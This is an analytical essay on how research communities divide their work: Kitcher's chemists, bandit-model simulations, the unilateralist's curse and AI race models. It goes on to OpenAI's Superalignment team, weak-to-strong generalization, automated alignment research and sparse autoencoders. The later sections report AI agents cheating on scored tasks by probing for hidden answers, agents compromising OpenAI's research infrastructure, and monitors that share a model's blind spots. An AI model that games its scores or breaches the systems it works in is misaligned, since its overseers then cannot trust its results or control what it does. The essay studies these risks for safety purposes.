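Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs, or guess at structures and build models of them from toy parts. They all agreed that X-rays gave a chemist a better chance, so they all used them. They never found the structure, because in this case only model-building would have worked.

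Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group should have split up, because extra people add less and less to a method that already has many people working on it. In one version of Kitcher's model, n people working on a method succeed with probability p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the probability of success with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 50% for X-rays and 25% for model-building. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods could not both succeed, so we can add their chances.

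| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Group's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49% |
| 19 | 1 | 53% |
| 15 | 5 | 63% |
| 12 | 8 | 65% |

The twentieth chemist to use X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance. If she builds models instead, she adds 4.5.

Kitcher showed that ambition can be enough to make the chemists divide the work, without any false beliefs. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has about a 2.5% chance of the prize, and one who switched to building models would have a 4.5% chance. They keep switching until 15 use X-rays and five build models, when nobody can gain by switching. The group's chance of finding the structure is then 63%, close to the best possible 65%.

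Ambition works less well if a method achieves little until several people work on it. Kitcher used a different curve for such methods. On that curve, if eight people are enough to realise either method's full potential, a chemist who switches to model-building alone cuts her chance of the prize from 2.5% to 1.1%, while four who switch together raise theirs to 3.1%. Kitcher pointed out that the head of a laboratory can move several people at once. A chemist acting alone would switch only if she thought model-building more than twice as promising as it is, and would then achieve little unless others joined her. An overconfident laboratory head may therefore be more useful to a field than an overconfident chemist acting alone.

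Kitcher's historical examples include Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston and kept defending this theory after almost all other chemists had abandoned it. Another is Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift when physicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible. Only du Toit was right, but Kitcher thinks both fields benefited from having someone give the unpopular theory a proper chance.

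A scientist can also work on a theory without believing it. Kitcher replied that someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has little reason to develop a theory she thinks is probably false. A scientist who cares about what the whole field discovers, or who wants the prize, does have a reason. Optimism is a third possible reason, but it is the only one that requires her to misjudge the theory's chance of being true.

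### Two methods and a misleading result

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but researchers in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2010 model have to find out by trying them. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains this kind of model with doctors who can prescribe an old drug with a known success rate or a new one with an unknown rate.

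In each round, every simulated researcher, or "agent", uses whichever method she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the agents she is in contact with. Nobody uses a method just to learn about it. If everyone drops the new method, the group gets no more evidence about it and never discovers its mistake.

A beta distribution represents an agent's belief about a method's success rate. An agent whose belief is Beta(3, 2) reasons as if she had already seen three successes and two failures, so she estimates a success rate of 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Each new success adds one to the first number, and each new failure adds one to the second. Suppose the old method succeeds 50% of the time, and two agents see the new method succeed in three of its first ten trials.

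| | Flexible agent | Stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the trials | Beta(3, 2), or 60% | Beta(20, 10), or 67% |
| Belief after 3 successes in 10 | Beta(6, 9), or 40% | Beta(23, 17), or 57.5% |
| What she does next | Returns to the old method | Continues with the new one |

If the new method's true rate is 60%, the flexible agent was about to abandon a better method because of bad luck. She gives up if she sees four or fewer successes in ten trials, which happens about 17% of the time with a method this good. The stubborn agent keeps using the method and averages six successes in ten. After about 15 more trials, the flexible agent, who sees these results, is back at 50% and ready to try the method again.

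If the true rate is 40%, the stubborn agent with typical results runs about 50 trials before her estimate falls to 50% and she quits, while the flexible agent quits after about five. If the stubborn agent begins with three successes in ten, which is slightly worse than typical, she quits after about 40. Her 50 trials produce about five fewer successes than the old method would have. If she instead rescues a method with a 60% rate, it produces one more success than the old method in every ten uses, so 50 uses by anyone in the field make up for that loss.

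The stubborn agent's initial estimate was both higher and firmer than the flexible agent's, but she continued because it was firmer. An equally hopeful agent with a Beta(4, 2) belief would have fallen from 67% to 44% and quit. One with a Beta(18, 12) belief would have started at 60%, like the flexible agent, but fallen only to 52.5% and continued. In Moore and Healy's terms, overprecision kept her from abandoning the method. If she really had seen 30 earlier trials, however, her confidence was justified.

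Overprecision can also keep people away from a good method. An agent with a belief of Beta(10, 20) estimates a 33% success rate and doesn't try the method. If the true rate is 60%, she needs to see about 50 of her colleagues' trials before she changes her mind. She does little harm as long as someone else is testing the method, but if everyone in the field shared her belief, no one would test it.

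### How often a group needs a stubborn member

Zollman simulated groups choosing between two methods whose success rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Agents who each heard from two neighbours settled on the better method more often than agents who all saw every result. When everyone shared everything, an unlucky run of early results could turn the whole group against the better method at once.

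Stubbornness also prevented this. When Zollman gave the agents much firmer starting beliefs, the groups that shared all their results became the most reliable. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a group needs "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for the group to test the alternatives and then ends.

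Zollman's real example was stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, because the researcher had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. In Zollman's account, most scientists then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for work supporting that idea. Other philosophers have questioned whether one study had so much influence, since the idea may already have lost most of its support. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success. But he could not get his results published, so his stubbornness did not help the field, and the authorities eventually fined him.

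Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that restricting communication usually brought no benefit. With ten agents who each made 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of restricting communication fell below two percentage points when the methods' success rates differed by one point, and it disappeared when they differed by 2.5. With 100 agents and a difference of 0.1 points, groups with limited communication always found the better method, but groups that shared everything found it 99% of the time. The groups with limited communication took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the groups that shared everything.

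Restricting communication helped only when learning was hard, either because the group was small, each round produced little data, or the methods were very similar. Rosenstock and colleagues thought it odd to withhold data just when data are scarce. They preferred to have some agents who are stubborn or keep exploring, or to require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. So their criticism is stronger against restricting communication than against stubbornness. But if a group would find the better method anyway, a stubborn member doesn't help and may delay agreement.

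Alignment research looks more like the hard case, since the field is small and has few decisive tests. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that we don't know which real communities these models describe. The models also assume that a method's success rate never changes, whereas an alignment method might work on today's systems and fail on more capable ones. In that case, a stubborn researcher's long run of good results on today's systems could persuade her colleagues to rely on the method for later ones.

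### Ignoring unwelcome evidence

The stubborn agent above changes her mind slowly, but she counts every result. People with confirmation bias are more likely to seek out and trust information that supports what they already believe. Critics have called this one of the most harmful biases in individual reasoning, as Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) note in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*. They added it to a model like Zollman's to find out how it affects groups.

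In their model, agents always accept their own results but may reject a colleague's. The chance that an agent accepts a result is λ^t, where λ is how likely the result seemed to her beforehand and t measures how intolerant she is. If t is 0, she accepts everything. If t is 0.5, the stubborn agent from the example would accept a report of seven successes in ten trials about 48% of the time and a report of three in ten about 17%.

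This bias made groups more likely to agree on the better method, because some agents kept testing a method after early results made it look bad. It also slowed agreement, sometimes by a lot, and helped little when the better method was easy to identify.

The result changed when agents rejected any report they found too unlikely. Groups then often split into camps that could no longer persuade each other. When this bias was strong, fewer agents reached true beliefs than in groups without it. A field can therefore benefit from a researcher who is hard to convince, but only if enough evidence would still change that researcher's mind.

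An agent who misleads others is more dangerous than one who is only overconfident. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some agents only try to win the others over to their view. Groups in this model did better with more communication, presumably because honest agents could see more honest results. An optimist who spends ten years on a doubtful method and reports her failures is useful to her colleagues, but one who reports only her successes is closer to Holman and Bruner's biased agents.

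Groups can also keep working on several methods without anyone being overconfident. In *Better than Best*, simulated agents who adopted a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform agents who always adopted the best one available. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving teamwork help because they temporarily preserve a variety of solutions, and that these include apparent faults such as communication errors. *The Mix Matters* finds that moving towards colleagues' opinions harms a group's research only if its members always work on the hypothesis they think most likely to be true. Researchers who are willing to explore can be persuaded by their colleagues and still test something else. A funder can also pay for work on several methods, so that researchers can keep accurate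 beliefs about all of them.

### When any one member can act for everyone

In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, where there were almost none. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought that a few "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate how the member of a group with the most favourable view of an action can decide for everyone when each member can act without the others' agreement.

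In this model, nobody is selfish or optimistic on average. Suppose five developers can each release the same AI system, and releasing it has a true value of −1 for society. Each developer estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the system if the estimate is above zero. Each has a 16% chance of making this mistake. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one releases the system.

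If all five share an optimistic bias of 0.5, each has a 31% chance of making the mistake, and someone releases the model 84% of the time. If only one has this bias, someone releases it 65% of the time. A cautious developer can't cancel out an optimistic one. Even a developer who would never release anything only reduces the chance of release from 58% to 50%, because the other four can still act, while a sufficiently optimistic developer can raise that chance to almost 100%.

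Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, for example by requiring a higher estimate before acting or by deciding together. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting rises from 0 for a single person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, compares several rules for deciding together, including majority voting and pooling everyone's information. The next table applies some of these rules to the five developers.

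| Rule for release | Harmful release (value −1), no bias | Harmful release, shared bias of 0.5 | Good release (value +1), no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one estimate is above 0 | 58% | 84% | Over 99% |
| Any one estimate is above 1 | 11% | 29% | 97% |
| Most estimates are above 0 | 3% | 17% | 97% |
| The average estimate is above 0 | 1% | 13% | 99% |

All three of the more cautious rules prevent most harmful releases and still allow nearly every good one. They work much less well against a shared bias, because developers who are wrong in the same direction will also vote wrongly. Requiring all five to approve could be too strict, since any one of them could block a release, and the group would block a good release with a value of 1 about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, with the most pessimistic member deciding for everyone.

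In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues raised a historical objection to their own argument. People who defied the majority have often brought about progress. If Galileo had deferred to others, he would have stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession to argue that society should welcome people who act alone.

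Bostrom and colleagues gave several possible replies. We may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. Past societies may also have been so hostile to new ideas that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance, and this hostility has since weakened, at least in science. Or humanity may have been lucky, which they thought plausible because the many separate gambles on new knowledge were really one large bet that science would turn out well.

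Galileo is also a poor comparison for someone releasing a dangerous product, because other astronomers could have checked his observations and ignored him if he had been wrong. His case is closer to that of the stubborn agent testing a new method. Austin's rabbits are a better comparison for a release that nobody can undo.

### How rivalry makes optimism worse

The developers in Bostrom and colleagues' model all want what is best for society. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models teams that each want to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

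The outcome depends on two other numbers, µ and e. The teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe system, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n), or at full safety if this is above 1. If µ and e are both 1, safety is 1/n, so the chance of a safe outcome is 50% with two teams and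 20% with five. Halving the enmity raises the chance with five teams to 40%.

More information makes this race more dangerous. If teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, then for the same values of µ and e the chance of a safe outcome falls to 1/(n + 1), or 33% for two teams and 17% for five. Teams that know they are behind have more reason to take risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

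Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams judge the danger correctly, but we can add optimism to their model. Suppose two teams have no information about capabilities, and one underestimates every risk of disaster by a tenth, so that it thinks a 50% risk is 45%. It reduces its safety from 50% to about 45%. Its rival, which judges the risk correctly, reduces its safety to 48% to keep up. If both teams make the same error, safety falls to 39%. If there are five teams and all of them make it, the chance of a safe outcome falls by more than half, from 20% to 9%.

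The model leaves out much that affects competition between real AI companies, such as regulation and customers who refuse to buy unsafe products. It also treats the race as a single contest with one winner. But it shows how a careful developer with accurate beliefs can take more risk because a rival is overconfident.

### Sharing, independence and the size of the loss

The effect of sharing information depends on what people share. The stubborn agent keeps a good method from being abandoned only if her colleagues see her results, and developers who pool their estimates make fewer harmful releases. But in the race model, teams that learn who is ahead take more risks. Alignment researchers would therefore want to publish how well safety methods work, including failures, without revealing how close their company is to a more powerful system, though a paper on a safety method may sometimes reveal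 both.

Independent errors help research because different people keep pursuing different methods, but they are dangerous when any developer can release a model alone. With five developers, a harmful release would then happen 58% of the time if their errors were independent, and 16% of the time if they all made exactly the same error. Requiring a majority vote is a better solution than making everyone think alike, because it would reduce the rate to 3% if errors stayed independent but leave it at 16% if they were identical. A vote also lets the field keep its disagreements without leaving the final decision to its most optimistic member.

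The case for stubbornness also depends on how much damage a failure does. In the two-method example, an agent who persists with a bad method loses about five successes over 50 trials and then stops. If each trial of the bad method also had a 1% chance of destroying the whole field, the flexible agent, who quits after about five trials, would run a total risk of about 5%, and the stubborn agent about 40%. Her persistence is acceptable if she tests the method in a contained experiment, where a failure wastes only time and money, but not if every test is an irreversible release.

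## OpenAI's plan to solve superintelligence alignment in four years

In Kitcher's model of the chemists, the head of a laboratory can give an unpopular method a fair trial by moving several people onto it at once. OpenAI tried something similar in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI system vastly smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, then its head of alignment.

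OpenAI was optimistic that alignment was tractable, though it admitted that it had no way of controlling a superintelligence and that existing methods would not be enough. It told machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment that this was "a tractable machine learning problem" to which they could make enormous contributions. It also set a demanding test of success, which required the team to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers that its solution worked.

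### Why Leike expected the plan to work

Leike had explained his reasoning seven months earlier, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He argued that people only need to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system at least as good as humans at alignment research, which can then work out how to align its more capable successors. This system could be easier to control than a general-purpose assistant, because it would not need internet access, a long memory or goals of its own. It also would not have to compete with other companies' products, so OpenAI could accept precautions that made it slower or less capable.

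People would still have to check its work, which Leike expected to be feasible because evaluation is usually easier than generation. For example, most people can compare two smartphones, but few can build a better one. He also cited peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions.

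That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. With 77% agreement, the second committee would still reject almost half of the papers the first accepted.

Leike acknowledged exceptions to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else's is genuine. If an AI system deliberately hid a flaw in a program, a person might find it easier to rewrite the program than to find the flaw. The principle is therefore least reliable when the automated researcher is trying to deceive the people checking it, one of the main dangers alignment research is supposed to prevent.

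Leike also thought the evidence so far was encouraging. OpenAI had used human ratings to train InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, and people preferred it to a model 100 times larger without that training. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview, he said there was an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year before.

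To justify that increase, the year's evidence had to be about 3.8 times more likely if the plan would work than if it would fail. Leike said he would have become more pessimistic if the early methods had failed, so he did let evidence count both ways. But the methods had succeeded on systems that people could supervise, and he expected them to fail on superhuman ones. Their success may have been nearly as likely even if the plan would eventually fail. Similarly, the shuttle's early safe flights were almost as likely under the engineers' estimate of the risk as under the managers'.

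Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked what would be left for an automated researcher to solve, since a useful one would have to be creative, able to plan and expert in how AI systems go wrong, and people would already have had to make such a system safe. Leike answered that it could start with small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, and that researchers could test whether it was becoming good at deception or at copying itself to other computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expressed a similar doubt in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, where he welcomed the commitment but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

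Automation could also speed up work on making AI more powerful. Leike thought alignment would gain more, because fewer people worked on it. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 people making AI more capable, and each group gets 10,000 AI workers. The second group starts ten times as large as the first but ends up only 9% larger. If a company instead divides the AI workers in proportion to the size of each group, the ratio stays at ten to one. Leike's argument therefore depends on companies giving alignment a disproportionately large share of their computing power.

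### A weak model teaching a strong one

Anyone supervising a superintelligence would be less capable than the system they were training. In December 2023, the team published its main result on this problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superintelligence.

They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained the large model, the "student", on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling on its performance. Their measure of success was:

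performance gap recovered = (student − weak model) ÷ (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 50%, of the gap. A student that copied all of the weak model's mistakes would score 60% and recover none of it.

In nearly every experiment, the student model did better than the model that taught it. It can do this because it has already learned a lot about the task in its earlier training. The labels mainly show it what the researchers want it to do.

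| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | Improvement tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even against the labels | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one | Better results, especially for the largest students |
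| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations, without people's preferences | About 10–20 percentage points more |

The chatbot task is the closest to how companies align their models, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. None of their improvements worked on every task, and they presented them as proof that the problem was tractable, not as methods ready for use.

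They also explained why the real problem could be harder. A superhuman model trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to repeat their mistakes. The student models had no comparable training in imitating smaller models. Their original training data may also have included similar questions with answers written by people, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a model to learn from.

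Later theoretical work supports some of this caution. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student's success depends on an accurate, well-calibrated teacher, and training too much on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

### The missing computing power

The team did not get the resources OpenAI had promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed about six people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or shares. They agreed that the team never received close to the promised 20%, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

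The promise was vague, which made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the leader best able to argue for its share. One source said the shortage had existed from the start.

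Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever made no such criticism in his parting statement and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

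Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. Kahn reports that they planned to put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe.

### What failed

The team's end is weak evidence about whether alignment is tractable. A company that wanted its computing power for products might have refused the team's requests whether or not the research was going well. The team lasted only ten of its planned 48 months, and nobody found out what it could have achieved with the promised resources.

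It is better evidence against Leike's belief that OpenAI would give the team enough computing power. In July 2023, he told Filan he was "pretty optimistic" that OpenAI would provide more than the team's 20% if the team needed it and had a good use for it. Within a year, managers were refusing requests for far less. Those refusals also weaken his argument that automation would help alignment more than it helped other AI research. A company that won't give 25 people the computing power it promised them may not give a generous share to automated alignment researchers either.

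Leike remained confident in the plan itself after he left OpenAI for Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he wrote that he had never been more optimistic about alignment. This suggests that he did not believe in the plan only because it suited OpenAI, though his incentives may not have changed much, since Anthropic also sells AI models. Leike had told Filan that it is "so easy to convince yourself" of what you have an incentive to believe, so he wanted independent auditors to check the team's work.

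### Did the plan need an optimistic deadline?

People often expect their own projects to take less time than similar projects have taken, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

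In another experiment, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About three-quarters of their thoughts were about their plans for the project, and only 7% were about past experience. The bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their experience of earlier assignments to the new one.

If Superalignment had overrun by the same proportion as the theses, it would have taken about six and a half years and finished in early 2030. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because many students have finished theses but nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, and some research problems are never solved.

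The four-year timeline was also partly a target. Leike told Filan that he wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still produce something in time if AI advanced quickly. He hoped to know after two years which techniques would align an automated researcher, to have nearly finished building it after three, and to use it in the last year to solve the rest of the problem. If AI models were not yet good enough to do the research, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

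Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of success within four years. This is consistent with Leike's 85%, which had no time limit. Both would be right if the plan had an 85% chance of working eventually and, if it did, about an 18% chance of working by July 2027.

There is little evidence that the deadline attracted people who would otherwise have stayed away. The team had about 20 members in July 2023, some of them from OpenAI's previous alignment team. Leike expected about 30 by the end of the year, but the team had about 25 when it closed. Some members may have joined because of the deadline, but nobody knows how many would have joined without it. OpenAI also promised the team a large amount of computing power but did not deliver it.

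A calibrated announcement could have given people much the same reason to join. OpenAI could have explained that the world might need a solution by mid-2027 and put the chance of having one by then at, say, one in seven. With payoffs like those the funder faced in the opening section, those odds would easily justify the work. It is less clear whether they would have persuaded OpenAI's leaders to promise 20% of their computing power.

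### Automated alignment research in 2026

OpenAI disbanded the team but is still trying to automate research. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman announced targets of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It said its AI systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

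OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI says it could also work on alignment. Leike's schedule had called for a nearly finished automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. The original deadline, July 2027, is seven months away, and OpenAI's new target falls eight months after it. To meet the original deadline as Leike planned, someone would have to build the automated researcher well ahead of OpenAI's current schedule.

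By August 2026, AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on a computer) were doing 3.1 days of work at OpenAI for every day of work by its human researchers. But people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down part of its training system.

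Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". The company's Claude models were writing almost all of the alignment team's research code, running standard experiments and testing other models for misbehaviour. But the team had made little progress in supervising AI on hard tasks with no clear measure of success, despite working on this for much of 2025. Leike hoped that automating the measurable work would still help enormously, because people spend only a small part of their time on work that needs judgement.

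At that point, the gains were still modest. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75–90 people with the tools can do the work of 100 without them, each does about 11–33% more. Much larger gains require nearly complete automation. If AI does 90% of the work and people's time is the limit, output can grow tenfold, and at 99% it can grow a hundredfold.

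In April 2026, Anthropic tested its models on a problem the Superalignment team had worked on, training a strong model with a weak one's labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap after spending seven days adjusting existing methods. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

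The 97% probably overstates the agents' progress, because they could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in programming. One of their top methods made no clear difference when the researchers tried it on a larger commercial model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the researchers chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much harder to score.

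A study from August 2026 came closer to Leike's plan of having AI systems align their successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, such as deception and flattery. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between a model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. The humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results.

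In a separate test, Anthropic asked a weaker Claude model to align an early version of a stronger one. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. People could still supervise both models, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

### Shared errors and work nobody can check

A reader of Leike's post raised another objection. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one AI model are likely to make the same ones. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a flaw, three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.8% of the time, while three copies with the same blind spot would all miss it 20% of the time. Leike had suggested asking models to repeat their most interesting experiments many times, but repetition doesn't help if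 they make the same error each time.

The reader added that research requires small judgements throughout, including how to organise a program and which results to plot. People therefore can't just check a few difficult decisions and leave the rest to AI.

Anthropic's experiments offer some support for this worry. When the nine agents all started from the same instructions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Giving each a different starting point solved that problem but would not necessarily remove errors they all share. In the August study, agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work. Anthropic found these attempts with a monitor that used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor could have missed any cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

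Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation has held up so far in one respect. Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they failed to predict any of the ways the agents would cheat. Some agents discovered hidden answers by changing one response at a time and seeing whether their score rose. If researchers can overlook this on a task they chose because it was easy to score, they may overlook much more on harder ones. Wen and colleagues also expect that agents trained only to get good results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. They suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand.

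Undetected errors matter more in some kinds of work than in others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular system more aligned, and conceptual research into what alignment should mean and how to measure it. Anthropic's agents have done well at the first two where a score was available, but conceptual research has no comparable score. If an AI system gave its developers a long argument that its successor would be safe, they would have no benchmark to check it against, and other copies of the same system would be poor judges.

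## Interpretability research and the hope of reverse-engineering models

If people can't judge an AI system's work from its arguments, they might learn more by looking inside the system. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's calculations in terms people understand. Engineers can read every number in a network, but training produced those numbers, and nobody knows what most of them mean. Completely reverse-engineering a network would be like recovering a program's source code from the ones and zeros a computer runs.

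Nobody can yet reverse-engineer a large model. Researchers' views on whether it is possible affect what they work on, because a team that hopes to explain a whole network builds different tools from one that expects only a partial explanation.

### Why safety researchers wanted a full explanation

A model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave in a situation nobody thought to test. According to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, a full explanation of how a model works would let researchers predict how it will act in new situations, change its goals safely, and check its alignment with high confidence.

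Interpretability researchers first tried to explain networks one neuron at a time. A neuron is a small unit that produces a single number. But many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons but must represent three concepts. It could represent them as the pairs of activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair identifies its concept when that concept is present alone, but if all three are present, the pairs add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

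If networks work like this, studying neurons one at a time won't reveal the concepts, but a tool that looks for rarely active combinations of neurons might.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find such combinations. Interest in SAEs grew after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. The numbers below are for an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

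1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations, the numbers it produces at one layer. Each word or part of a word gives a list, x, of 3,584 numbers.
2. The SAE converts x into a much longer list of 131,072 numbers. Each one is the strength of a "feature", and almost all of them are zero for any given word.
3. Every feature has its own fixed list of 3,584 numbers. The SAE multiplies each active feature's list by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.
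4. Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (number of active features)

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second, the sparsity penalty, increases with the number of active features. Suppose λ is 0.5 and three active features leave a squared error of 2.0, for a loss of 3.5. Adding a fourth feature lowers the loss to 3.2 if it cuts the error to 1.2, but raises the loss to 3.8 if it cuts the error only to 1.8.

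The SAE is trained without a list of concepts, so researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They hoped that most features would match a concept a person could name, such as a programming language or an insult.

### What counted as success

The model's real concepts are unknown, so researchers could not check the features against them. They mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features.

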